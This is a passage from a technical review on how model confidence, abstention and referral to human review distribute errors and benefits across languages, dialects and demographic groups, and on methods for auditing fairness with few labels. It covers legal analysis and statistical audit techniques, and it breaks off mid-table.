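Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can make the model more confident in languages missing from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three models on data from well-resourced languages and tested them on exam questions in 42 languages. With one of the tuning sets, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 43.9%, but its calibration error tripled from 0.023 to 0.071. Gemma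 2 2B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, while its calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence increased but accuracy did not.

Label smoothing removed most of the added error. This method sets the target probability for the right answer slightly below 1 during training and spreads the remainder over the alternatives, which discourages extreme confidence. It reduced Gemma's calibration error to 0.044 with almost no loss of accuracy, and it required no data in the less-resourced languages.

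Huang and colleagues measured calibration, not ranking, so their results don't show whether tuning makes errors harder to find. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally improved the ranking from token probability, even as it worsened calibration. A tuned model's confidence could therefore be more misleading to someone who reads it as the probability of being correct, but more useful to an evaluator who sorts predictions by it. Terranova and colleagues' comparison doesn't include languages as poorly resourced as Yoruba.

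### Dialects

Dialect speakers can also be at a disadvantage within a well-resourced language. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite exam questions in African American English and gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85% to 71% on social science and from 80% to 69% on the humanities, but only from 64% to 62% on logic puzzles. Native speakers rated the rewriting method 8 out of 10 for realism. About 94% of the rewritten questions kept their meaning when turned back into standard English, so changes in meaning could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

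These figures show that accuracy fell on the dialect versions, but not whether confidence fell too. The multilingual results suggest that it might fall too little, but a dialect shares most of its vocabulary with the standard language, and a model may treat an unfamiliar construction as a familiar one. Testing this would require comparing the models' confidence on both versions of each question, ideally with questions written by speakers of the dialect. Auditing real traffic by dialect would also be harder than auditing it by language, because software identifies Swahili far more reliably than it identifies a dialect in a short message, and many speakers switch between dialects.

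## Who bears the cost when low confidence triggers a review?

A system can respond to a low-confidence prediction by withholding it, showing it with a warning, or passing the case to a person or a larger model. If one group receives more low-confidence predictions than another, its members get this treatment more often. Whether this harms them depends on the quality of the decision that follows.

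Suppose a system refers 100 of every 1,000 people in group A to human reviewers and 300 of every 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the model would have been correct on 65% of the referred cases. If the reviewers are correct on 80% of them, the referrals add 15 correct decisions in group A and 45 in group B. If the reviewers are correct on only 60%, the referrals remove 5 correct decisions in group A and 15 in group B. The higher referral rate can therefore help or harm group B, before counting any delay.

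### Two tracks under UK law

Sargeant and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases in which a model assists a human decision-maker. In one, a lender decides whether to grant a loan, and in the other, a judge decides how strictly to sentence someone who might reoffend. These cases show how the law might apply, but not how often anyone is harmed.

In both cases, the system intervenes when a prediction's entropy reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, for example, it would intervene whenever the predicted probability was between about 0.32 and 0.68. Under selective abstention, the decision-maker has to decide without seeing these predictions. Under selective friction, the decision-maker sees every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones.

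If a lending model abstains when its confidence is low, applicants with confident predictions get a quick and fairly consistent decision, while the others wait longer and depend on the judgement of an individual loan officer. Two people who are equally likely to repay could get different treatment because the model has less data about one person's group. Review doesn't necessarily bring better information, because the loan officer doesn't know who will repay either. In sentencing, judges normally decide without a prediction, and whether losing it hurts a defendant depends on the judge.

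Direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold is unlikely to qualify, because entropy also depends on data quality, conflicting features and how well the model fits. They consider indirect discrimination more plausible. A court would ask three things:

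- **Is there a rule that applies to everyone?** The threshold is such a rule, which the Act calls a "provision, criterion or practice".
- **Does it put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage?** Sargeant and colleagues argue that more frequent diversion into a slower, less consistent process is enough.
- **Is it a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim?** Reducing wrong decisions is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that unaided review achieves it. The lender would also have to explain why a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the model or showing a warning, would not do.

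Uncertainty is not consistently higher for underrepresented groups, so a claimant would need figures from the specific system to show that its review threshold puts a group at a disadvantage. A threshold could also disadvantage a larger group, such as the Black defendants in COMPAS.

Sargeant and colleagues list separate thresholds for each group among the less discriminatory alternatives. Such thresholds could create a new legal problem. A threshold that depends on race openly uses a protected characteristic, and the law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination.

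Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they use a system. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and this finding did not require proof of bias. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body is unlikely to meet the duty if it buys a model without asking how well calibrated it is within groups. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

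### Would a warning be better?

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds. It keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the prediction, which may be informative even when uncertain. This makes the warning easier to defend as proportionate, although it could still be unlawful if it led to worse decisions about a protected group.

Sargeant and colleagues are much less sure that warnings improve decisions. In their most troubling scenario, the model predicts with low confidence that an applicant will repay, and the lender treats the flag as a reason to refuse. The applicant would have done better without human involvement. A lender could also correct an unfavourable prediction about someone from a group with little data, but they cite evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

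Decision-makers may also ignore the warning. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool behind the data set, but required five written warnings with each report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and tend to anchor on its scores.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards, including the right to contest a decision, apply when a significant decision involves "no meaningful human involvement". This gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who approves whatever the model predicts, since they might then avoid the safeguards. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording each prediction's entropy, whether it triggered a flag, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. These records could show whether flags lead to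 more refusals for some groups than for others.

### When referral is a benefit

Referral can burden a loan applicant, but someone who asks a small language model a question usually benefits from being referred to a larger one. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied how a confidence ranking distributes this benefit among English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They tested three pairs of models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each pair had a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. The larger model was more accurate in every comparison, by 8.5 to 32.6 percentage points.

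The study measured confidence by the gap in probability between the small model's top two options. Questions in all four languages were then ranked together, and the half with the lowest confidence went to the larger model. Across the nine combinations of model pair and benchmark, the difference in referral rate between the most-referred and least-referred languages ranged from 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points.

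Equal quotas, which send on the least confident half of the questions in each language, removed this gap. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the single ranking's in seven of the nine combinations. Equal quotas lowered it by 0.69 points in one of the other two and raised it by 0.38 points in the other. The table shows averages over all nine.

| Language | Share sent on by the single ranking | Accuracy, single ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
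|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Hossen and colleagues conclude that the single ranking most clearly disadvantages English speakers, though Bangla had the fewest referrals in three combinations and Urdu in one. But English also had the highest accuracy, so on average the single ranking gave more help to the languages with lower accuracy. Equal access to the larger model is a reasonable goal, but here equal quotas slightly favoured English, widening its average accuracy lead over Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points.

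Fair allocation also helps less if confidence selects the wrong questions. Hossen and colleagues measured how well low confidence identified errors that the larger model would correct. The average AUROC was 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.705 for topic classification, but only 0.510 for a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. On that benchmark, even among the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong. Sending the least confident half of the questions to the larger model gave an accuracy of 20% to 25%, which for two of the three model pairs was no better than choosing questions at random. A perfect choice of the same number of questions would have given 33% to 36%. Confidence may be a better guide in larger models, but for questions like these, neither a single ranking nor equal quotas would direct help to the questions that need it.

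### Equalised coverage

Equalised coverage, an older proposal than equal quotas, controls how reliable a statement of uncertainty is for each group rather than how often each group is referred. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies it to models that predict a range instead of a single number. "Coverage" here means how often the range contains the true value, not the share of cases a model answers.

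Octadion and colleagues follow the same idea when they set separate thresholds for sets of labels. For ranges, the method gives each group its own margin, just wide enough to reach the target (such as 90%) on that group's calibration data. Romano and colleagues tested it on survey records of 15,656 people, predicting how much health care each person used.

| Method | Ranges containing the true value, non-white / white | Average width, non-white / white |
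|---|---|---|
| One margin for everyone | 92.0% / 87.1% | 2.91 / 2.91 |
| A separate margin for each group | 90.4% / 90.2% | 2.74 / 3.15 |

The separate margins make the ranges equally reliable for both groups, but no longer equally wide. White people, the smaller group in these data, now get wider and so less informative ranges. Romano and colleagues argue that this difference should be visible because it shows users that the model is less precise for one group and may prompt people to collect more data.

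Equalised coverage also needs group labels and enough calibration examples in every group. With a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine examples gets an unlimited range, which is useless. Small groups are more likely when groups combine several attributes. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) explains that the standard approach calibrates each combination separately, so three attributes with two, four and five values make 40 groups. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) points out that even when groups have equal coverage rates overall, the rates can differ among people with the same true outcome, especially an extreme one. For example, ranges could be equally reliable for two ethnic groups as a whole but less reliable for the heaviest users of health care in one of them.

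If a system refers every case with a wide range to a reviewer, equalising coverage will send more people from the harder-to-predict group to review. It can also make the model less helpful to reviewers handling that group's cases. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this second effect in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), asking 600 people to classify photographs, biographies or voice recordings. Some had no help from a model, while others saw its set of possible labels, produced using either a single threshold for everyone or separate thresholds that equalised coverage.

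Cresswell and colleagues calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer for each group of people shown in the material. The benefit ratio in the table is the largest of these improvements divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task and groups | Largest difference in average set size, single / separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, single / separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
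| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 0.75 / 3.16 | 1.26 / 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 0.03 / 0.43 | 1.12 / 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 0.07 / 0.71 | 1.01 / 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. To reach the same coverage for a harder group, the model had to offer longer lists, which help people less. In the photograph task, the lists with equalised coverage raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the drop was not statistically significant.

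Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead. In their own biography task, however, a third method gave almost equal set sizes, with a difference of 0.01, but had a benefit ratio of 1.34. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human participants and again found that benefits were more even when set sizes were more equal. This is a correlation, and equalizing set sizes gives up equal reliability, since the sets for a harder group will more often omit the right answer.

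The experiment with human participants only partly addresses the doubts about warnings. Participants usually did better with the sets, but the comparison group saw no predictions, so the improvement could have come from the predictions themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding a warning to a prediction would help.

### Abstention rules that consider fairness

*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining on uncertain cases did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. On five of six fairness measures, a method that did not abstain performed best.

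Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, build the balance into the rule. The user chooses the share α_s of each group s that the model will answer. The rule then minimises the error rate on answered cases under two conditions:

P(answered | group s) = α_s

P(positive decision | answered, group s) = the same value for every group

A lender could use this rule to refer every group equally often and approve the same share of the applicants the model answers in each group. It could also give a disadvantaged group more human review. The position and width of the band of probabilities that triggers a referral depend on the group, and the band need not be centred on 0.5. The model may therefore refer an applicant in one group and answer an equally uncertain applicant in another. The rule also equalises approval rates even if the groups' true repayment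 rates differ. The guarantee covers only the cases the model answers, and Schreuder and Chzhen warn that they assume reviewers treat the others accurately and fairly.

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, look for unfairness in individual predictions. Their method, IFAC, first finds subgroups with suspicious patterns of predictions. For example, the model disproportionately predicts low incomes for Black women in their thirties who work in management. For each person in such a subgroup, IFAC compares the ten most similar white men in the training data with the ten most similar people from all other groups. If the share with high incomes is more than 30 percentage points higher among the white men, IFAC treats the low-income prediction as unfair.

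| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Appears fair | Keep it | Refer it to a person |
| Appears unfair | Refer it to a person | Reverse it |

IFAC can therefore send confident errors to review, which a rule based only on uncertainty would miss. On income data, with the models set to answer about 80% of cases, the share of high earners that the model missed differed between groups by up to 0.4 when it abstained only on uncertain predictions, and by up to 0.2 with IFAC. Accuracy on the answered cases was 83% with abstention based on uncertainty and 80% with IFAC. It was 78% when the same model answered every case.

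IFAC gives up equal referral rates as well as some accuracy. It sends people to review partly because of their race and sex, so it could recreate the two-track process that worries Sargeant and colleagues. But it does give the reviewer a reason for the referral. In one example, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman under review, so a reviewer might reasonably keep the low-income prediction. In another, the men matched the woman on both, which gave the reviewer grounds to override the prediction. No one has tested whether real reviewers would use the explanations this way.

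### Abstaining less on small groups

To avoid referring people merely because their group is small, O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, propose abstaining only when there is enough evidence to rule out both possible answers. They divide the data into cells of people who match on every recorded variable. If T of the N people in a cell have the outcome, the estimate of the true rate is a distribution,

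Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1)

which becomes narrower as N grows. The method then tests whether it is plausible that everyone in the cell has the outcome, or that nobody does.

Suppose 3 of the 6 people in a cell have the outcome. Six people are too few to rule out either possibility, so the method chooses the answer that best fits the larger groups the cell belongs to. If 51 of 100 people have the outcome, the evidence rules out both, and the method abstains. In COMPAS, it abstains on a cell of 126 men with similar records, 45% of whom reoffended. Three ordinary models predicted that none of these men would reoffend.

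This rule applies the same standard of evidence to every cell, but it abstains on 9.6% of people in COMPAS, 11.3% in a set of bank marketing records and 50.4% in the Adult income data. It also works only with categories, so variables such as age must be divided into bands. Its accuracy is 77.6% on the COMPAS cases it predicts, compared with 68.7% for the best ordinary model. However, it had access to all the outcomes on which it was scored, while the ordinary models trained on 80% of them. With fewer than four people per cell on average, the advantage may not carry over to new defendants.

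The rule probably shifts abstentions towards the majority. In the Adult data, 37% of non-white people are in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people, and the cells on which the method abstains contain about 360 people on average. People in small cells avoid the delay of a review, but they may get an answer based on larger groups whose pattern does not fit them, in which case a referral might have been better.

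## Can a confidence-based audit stand in for a group-based audit?

A confidence-based audit cannot replace a group-based one, because a model can be just as confident in its predictions for a group when they are often wrong as when they are usually right. Group-based audits also have serious gaps. Several methods need fewer labels than a full audit.

### The two procedures

In a confidence-based audit, an evaluator runs the model on a sample of cases and flags those where its confidence falls below a threshold. The evaluator then looks for anything the flagged cases have in common, such as a dialect or a type of scanner. This requires only the cases and the model's outputs. The audit produces a list of cases and perhaps a guess about a group that the model serves badly.

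In a group-based audit, the evaluator first names the groups and chooses a measure of performance, such as the error rate. The evaluator then collects cases the model has not trained on, each with a correct answer and a group label, calculates the measure for each group, and compares it with a benchmark, usually the overall average. This gives an estimate of each group's disparity, with a margin of error.

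Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, write the disparity for a group G as

ε_G = (average of the measure within G) − benchmark

They use it for certification, which tests whether the disparities of all the listed groups could be zero, and for flagging, which lists the groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance. On COMPAS, they flagged Black men under 25 for an unusually high rate of positive predictions and white women for an unusually low one. This comparison counts predictions rather than errors, so it doesn't require knowing who reoffended, but it doesn't show for whom the model was wrong.

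A model receives a certificate whenever the data are consistent with no disparity, but this doesn't prove that there is none. A small sample is consistent with a wide range of disparities, so a model can pass because the evaluator has too few cases from a group.

### What each audit misses

| Prediction | Confidence-based audit | Group-based audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure and wrong | Flags it | Counts it as an error |
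| Unsure and right | Flags it, although there is no error to find | Counts it as a success |
| Confident and wrong | Misses it | Counts it as an error |
| Confident and right | Passes over it | Counts it as a success |

A confidence-based audit misses errors the model makes with high confidence, which can make up most of the errors for a group the model serves badly. A group-based audit counts those errors, but only for the groups it was set up to check.

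A group-based audit can also miss a disparity. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the people in each of two groups. In one group, nearly all of the right answers would stay the same if the model were trained on a different sample. In the other, a third of them could easily have been wrong. The audit shows no disparity because the error rates are equal, even though many people in the second group got a right answer by luck. Retraining can reveal this, as it did for Cooper and colleagues on COMPAS, but a single model's error rate cannot.

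### The same confidence, different errors

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a small group, and reports 0.95 confidence in every answer. In one case, it makes 25 errors on the small group and 475 on everyone else, so its accuracy for the small group is 95%. In another case, it makes 200 errors on the small group and 300 on everyone else, so its accuracy for the small group is 60%.

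The file of predictions and confidences is identical in both worlds, so any calculation based on that file gives the same result. Ensemble disagreement and atypicality are also identical, because they depend only on the inputs and the trained models, which are the same in both worlds. Group labels alone wouldn't distinguish the worlds either. They would show which 500 people belong to the group, but the model's confidence in its prediction for each of them would still be 0.95.

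Right answers without group labels may not be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The model makes 500 errors in both, so in each it is 95% accurate overall and passes a calibration check on the whole population. An evaluator needs some right answers and some way to identify the group.

The inference would be possible if the model were calibrated within the group. Its accuracy there would then equal its average confidence, and the expected number of errors would be 500 × 0.05, or 25. The evaluator would need group labels but not the correct answers. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) start from this calculation in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* and warn that it gives a biased estimate when the scores are not calibrated. The bias can be large, as it would be for the Hispanic college graduates in the survey that Rafe and Das used.

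Checking the assumption requires correct answers for people known or believed to be in the group, which is the same kind of data a group-based audit needs. A few may be enough when the failure is severe. With correct answers for 40 randomly chosen members, an evaluator would find about 2 wrong predictions in the first world and about 16 in the second. An outside evaluator has another reason to check calibration instead of assuming it, because whoever controls a model can also shape its confidence.

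### Where the confidence-based audit has an advantage

A confidence-based audit can reveal a group that nobody thought to list. In the mammography study by Lu and colleagues, an evaluator who reviewed the most variable predictions might have noticed the rarest scanners, whereas an audit by race and age would not have compared scanners. The evaluator would still have needed correct labels to confirm that the model performed worse on images from those scanners.

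Missing demographic records can hinder a group-based audit even where the government requires one. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) note in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* that the US tax authority does not collect data on race, although executive orders have directed agencies to assess whether their programmes treat groups unequally.

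Even when group records exist, their categories may be too coarse. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) audits a hospital model by comparing white patients with all other patients. If such a model were right about 90% of one non-white group and 70% of another of equal size, the audit would show only the combined 80%. Checking one attribute at a time can also hide differences. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's error varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than comparisons by age or race alone suggested.

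Finer categories each contain fewer people. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates for small groups of patients, and *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) shows that a real test set can, by chance, badly overstate or understate a model's performance on a subgroup.

### Methods between the two audits

| Method | Right answers | Group labels | Result |
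|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based audit | None | None | A list of low-confidence cases |
| Group-based audit | All test cases | All test cases | A disparity for each listed group |
| Estimated group membership | All test cases, if comparing error rates | None, but it needs other data that link names or places to groups | A disparity that may be too large or too small |
| Estimated membership with some true labels | All test cases, if comparing error rates | A small share of cases | A range for the disparity |
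| Labelled and unlabelled cases combined | A small share of cases | All test cases | A more precise disparity |
| Subgroup search | All test cases | None, if other variables distinguish the group | Descriptions of badly served subgroups |
| Worst-case evaluation | All test cases | None, if other variables distinguish the group | The loss on the worst subpopulation of a given size |

### Estimating who belongs to a group

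US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. One such estimate supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, but later studies found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two invented lending policies.

In both examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. An evaluator who knows only where people live assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points, but the evaluator calculates rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

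The other policy favours group B within each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poor | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

The true rates are 55% for A and 45% for B, a gap of 10 points, but the evaluator calculates 73% and 27%, a gap of 46.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting applicants instead of assigning each one to a single group. Each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. In the first example this gives the right gap of 40 points. In the second it gives about 18 points, which is closer to the truth but still too high. Weighting is accurate only if people from different groups in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval.

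They then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded race, estimating each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract. Assigning each applicant to a group overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated the gaps because most applicants lived in tracts where white people had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

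The group estimates also come with probabilities, and keeping only the most confident estimates tended to increase the overstatement. When Chen and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants they could not assign to any group rose from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who remained lived mostly in segregated tracts, where Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often than elsewhere.

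Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, use only confident group estimates, but to train a model rather than to audit one. A neural network predicts each person's group, and the training enforces fairness only among people whose group it predicts with low uncertainty. On five data sets, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than ordinary group estimates. This doesn't show that the same selection would measure a disparity well. Kenfack and colleagues don't study measurement, and assume that a small set of cases with true group labels and right answers is available for it. They also cite a finding by Awasthi and colleagues that a more accurate group classifier does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of bias.

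A small number of true group labels can show which way the estimates err. Elzayn and colleagues calculate two estimates of a disparity. One is the weighted estimate. The other is the slope of a line that predicts the outcome from the estimated probability of belonging to the group. They prove that, in a large sample,

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(f, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(f, b | B)] / Var(b)

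Here B is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, b is the estimated probability of membership, and f is the outcome being compared, such as an approval or an error. If the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. An auditor can use the true labels to check the signs.

In the second lending example, the signs differ. Members of A do worse than their neighbours, but both groups do better in the neighbourhood where A is more common. The two estimates are 18 and 115 points, and the true gap of 10 lies outside that range. An evaluator with enough true labels would see that the condition fails and discard the range.

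Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict whether Black and non-Black people will vote, in six US states. They used the true race of only 1,500 voters in each sample of 150,000. After allowing for sampling error, the method's range contained the true gap in every comparison. The ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method. The earlier method's ranges consistently ran from −50 to 50 points, so they could not show which group was worse off.

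### Making a few right answers go further

Other methods assume that the evaluator knows everyone's group but has labels for only a few cases. Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to estimate how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy in each group, then apply that relation to the unlabelled cases and average the results. They therefore estimate how miscalibrated the model is within each group instead of assuming that it is calibrated.

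With only 10 labelled cases from the Adult income data, adding unlabelled cases reduced the typical error in the estimated gap in a neural network's accuracy between racial groups from 16.5 to 3.9 percentage points. By the paper's calculation, labelled data alone could require about 96,000 cases to measure a 5-point gap in true positive rates to within a point.

Ten cases provide little information about calibration in a small group. White people make up 86% of this test set, so ten random cases include, on average, fewer than two people from other groups. The method therefore relies on a prior, a starting assumption centred on calibrated scores and similar groups. The good result suggests that these assumptions were roughly true of the models tested. A handful of labels might not overcome the prior for a group like the one in the second world, where the model's confidence is 0.95 but its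 accuracy is 60%. Ji and colleagues also found that their margins of error became too narrow as the number of labels grew, probably because the assumed shape of the calibration curve was wrong.

Gao and Gronsbell found mild bias in this method in one simulation and substantial bias in another. Their method fits a regression to the labelled cases in each group to predict the right answer from the model's score and other recorded variables. It then uses those predictions in place of the missing answers for the unlabelled cases. With enough labelled data, the estimate approaches the true disparity even if the regression has the wrong form, although in that case it may be no more precise than an estimate from the labelled cases alone.

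They applied it to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Clinicians had reviewed the records of 416 patients, and another 26,925 patients had no confirmed diagnosis. Adding the unlabelled patients cut the variance of the estimates by up to 64%.

| Data used | Accuracy for non-white minus white patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 416 labelled patients | 8.5 points | −0.6 to 17.6 |
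| Labelled and unlabelled patients | 9.0 points | 0.5 to 17.4 |

Gao and Gronsbell conclude that an audit of the labelled patients alone would have missed this gap. That holds at the 5% significance level, but the confidence interval for the accuracy gap became only about 7% narrower, and its lower end moved from just below zero to just above. They also compared several other measures, which makes it more likely that one would be significant by chance. Precision improved more for the true positive rate. The model was more accurate for non-white patients, the smaller group, perhaps partly because a smaller share of them had depression (18%, compared with 26% of white patients).

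The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample. An evaluator who has correct labels only for low-confidence predictions cannot use it, because those cases provide little evidence of how often the confident predictions are wrong.

### Searching for groups nobody named

An evaluator who has the right answer for every test case can search for groups the model serves badly instead of listing groups in advance, but the number of possible groups is large. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 9,120 groups defined by three conditions, such as "female, over 60 and diabetic". Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 456 false alarms even if the model treated every group equally well.

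Multicalibration is a demanding standard that applies to many overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues discuss, consider all the groups that a chosen family of rules can describe. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group g in the family and every score v,

average outcome among members of g with score v ≈ v

This is the assumption that would make the confidence-based audit work, extended to every group in the family. To satisfy it, a developer searches for a group and score where the average outcome differs from the score, corrects the score for that group, and repeats the search. In the second world, if the search could identify the small group, the developer would find 500 predictions with 0.95 confidence that are right only 60% of the time, and would lower their confidence to 0.60. A review of the least confident predictions would then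 start with that group. But the search requires the correct answers, so confidence becomes informative about the group only after someone has measured the errors.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes the unfairness tree, which splits patients into subgroups according to how far predicted risks differ from outcomes. For each variable, the method compares how actual and predicted events are distributed across its values. If patients under 60 account for 20% of the deaths but 30% of the predicted deaths, the difference at age 60 is 10 percentage points. The method takes the largest difference for each variable and checks whether it exceeds what randomly reshuffling the data would produce. It then splits the patients on the variable with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the process within each part.

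In simulations with 1,000 cases, the tree wrongly reported a disparity in 4.8% of runs when none existed. It detected strong miscalibration in 94% of runs, and identified the variables responsible in 92% of runs when the miscalibration was large but only 6% when the miscalibration was small. Because the comparison uses shares, it would also miss a model that overestimated everyone's risk by the same proportion.

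Neher and Wolfson then examined six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using trial data from 30,510 patients. All six performed similarly overall. For one of them, the tree found a group of 5,013 patients whose risk the model substantially underestimated. These patients were outside the United States, had a long time to relief, and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. An evaluator would probably not have listed this group in advance, though it made up about 27% of the patients used for the search. Neher and Wolfson describe the size of such gaps as exploratory, because they used the same data to select the subgroup and measure its gap. When they checked the subgroups on separate patients, the estimates were strongly correlated with the original ones.

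Neher and Wolfson also show that a recorded outcome is not always the right one to check a prediction against. If doctors give effective treatment to the patients a model marks as high-risk, more of them survive, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened to each patient under a single reference treatment.

### The worst group of a given size

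Li and colleagues ask how badly a model could perform on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. If μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with attributes Z, the worst-case loss is

W_α = the highest average of μ(Z) over any subpopulation with a share of at least α

This equals the average of μ(Z) over the share α of people for whom μ(Z) is highest. The estimation method trains a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from the attributes. It then averages the highest share α of that model's predictions on the rest of the test data and corrects for the model's errors.

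Predicting the loss before averaging is important because random errors can otherwise look like a group with a high error rate. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people purely at random. The 5% of cases with the highest individual losses are all errors, so averaging them would give an error rate of 100%. But no attribute predicts the errors, so the predicted loss μ(Z) is 10% for everyone, and the worst-case error rate is also 10%.

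For the warfarin data, which covered 4,788 patients, Li and colleagues set α at 5% because the smallest racial group made up 5% of patients aged 50 or over. The loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well on these patients as more complex models, which supports choosing the simpler model, but none of the models served them well.

A test on satellite images shows that the method can change which model an evaluator selects. Four models classified land use with 59% to 61% accuracy on images from the same years as their training data. A model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but one built on CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from later years, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images of Africa, where all four did worst, it reached 38% compared with 31% to 33%. This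 evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one data set and earlier research had already found CLIP models unusually robust.

Neither worst-case evaluation nor a subgroup search can find a group that the recorded variables do not distinguish. In the earlier lending example, where everyone has the same job history, the model is wrong about 295 of the 5,050 applicants, including 45 of the 50 in the small group. If job history is the only recorded variable, every applicant has an expected error rate of 5.8%, so the worst-case error rate is also 5.8% for any α. To find the small group, the evaluator needs group labels or another variable that closely tracks group membership.

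## How should a fairness or safety evaluation use confidence?

A fairness evaluation needs enough labelled cases from every group, and labels cost money. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

random cases. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 384 cases. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a random sample of 384 contains about eight of its members, and the evaluator would have to label about 19,200 random cases to reach 384 of them.

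Labelling only members of the group avoids this drawback, but evaluators then can't compare the group with anyone else or find a problem in a group that nobody listed. A mixed sample is better for both purposes.

### A sample in three parts

Suppose a model has made a million predictions, 20,000 of them about a small group. The evaluator randomly selects 0.1% of all predictions, another 1.4% of those about the group, and another 0.5% of those with low confidence. A low-confidence prediction about a member of the group then has a 2% chance of selection, and a confident prediction about anyone else has a 0.1% chance.

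| | Cases | Selection probability | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, low confidence | 5,000 | 2.0% | 100 | 28 | 1,400 |
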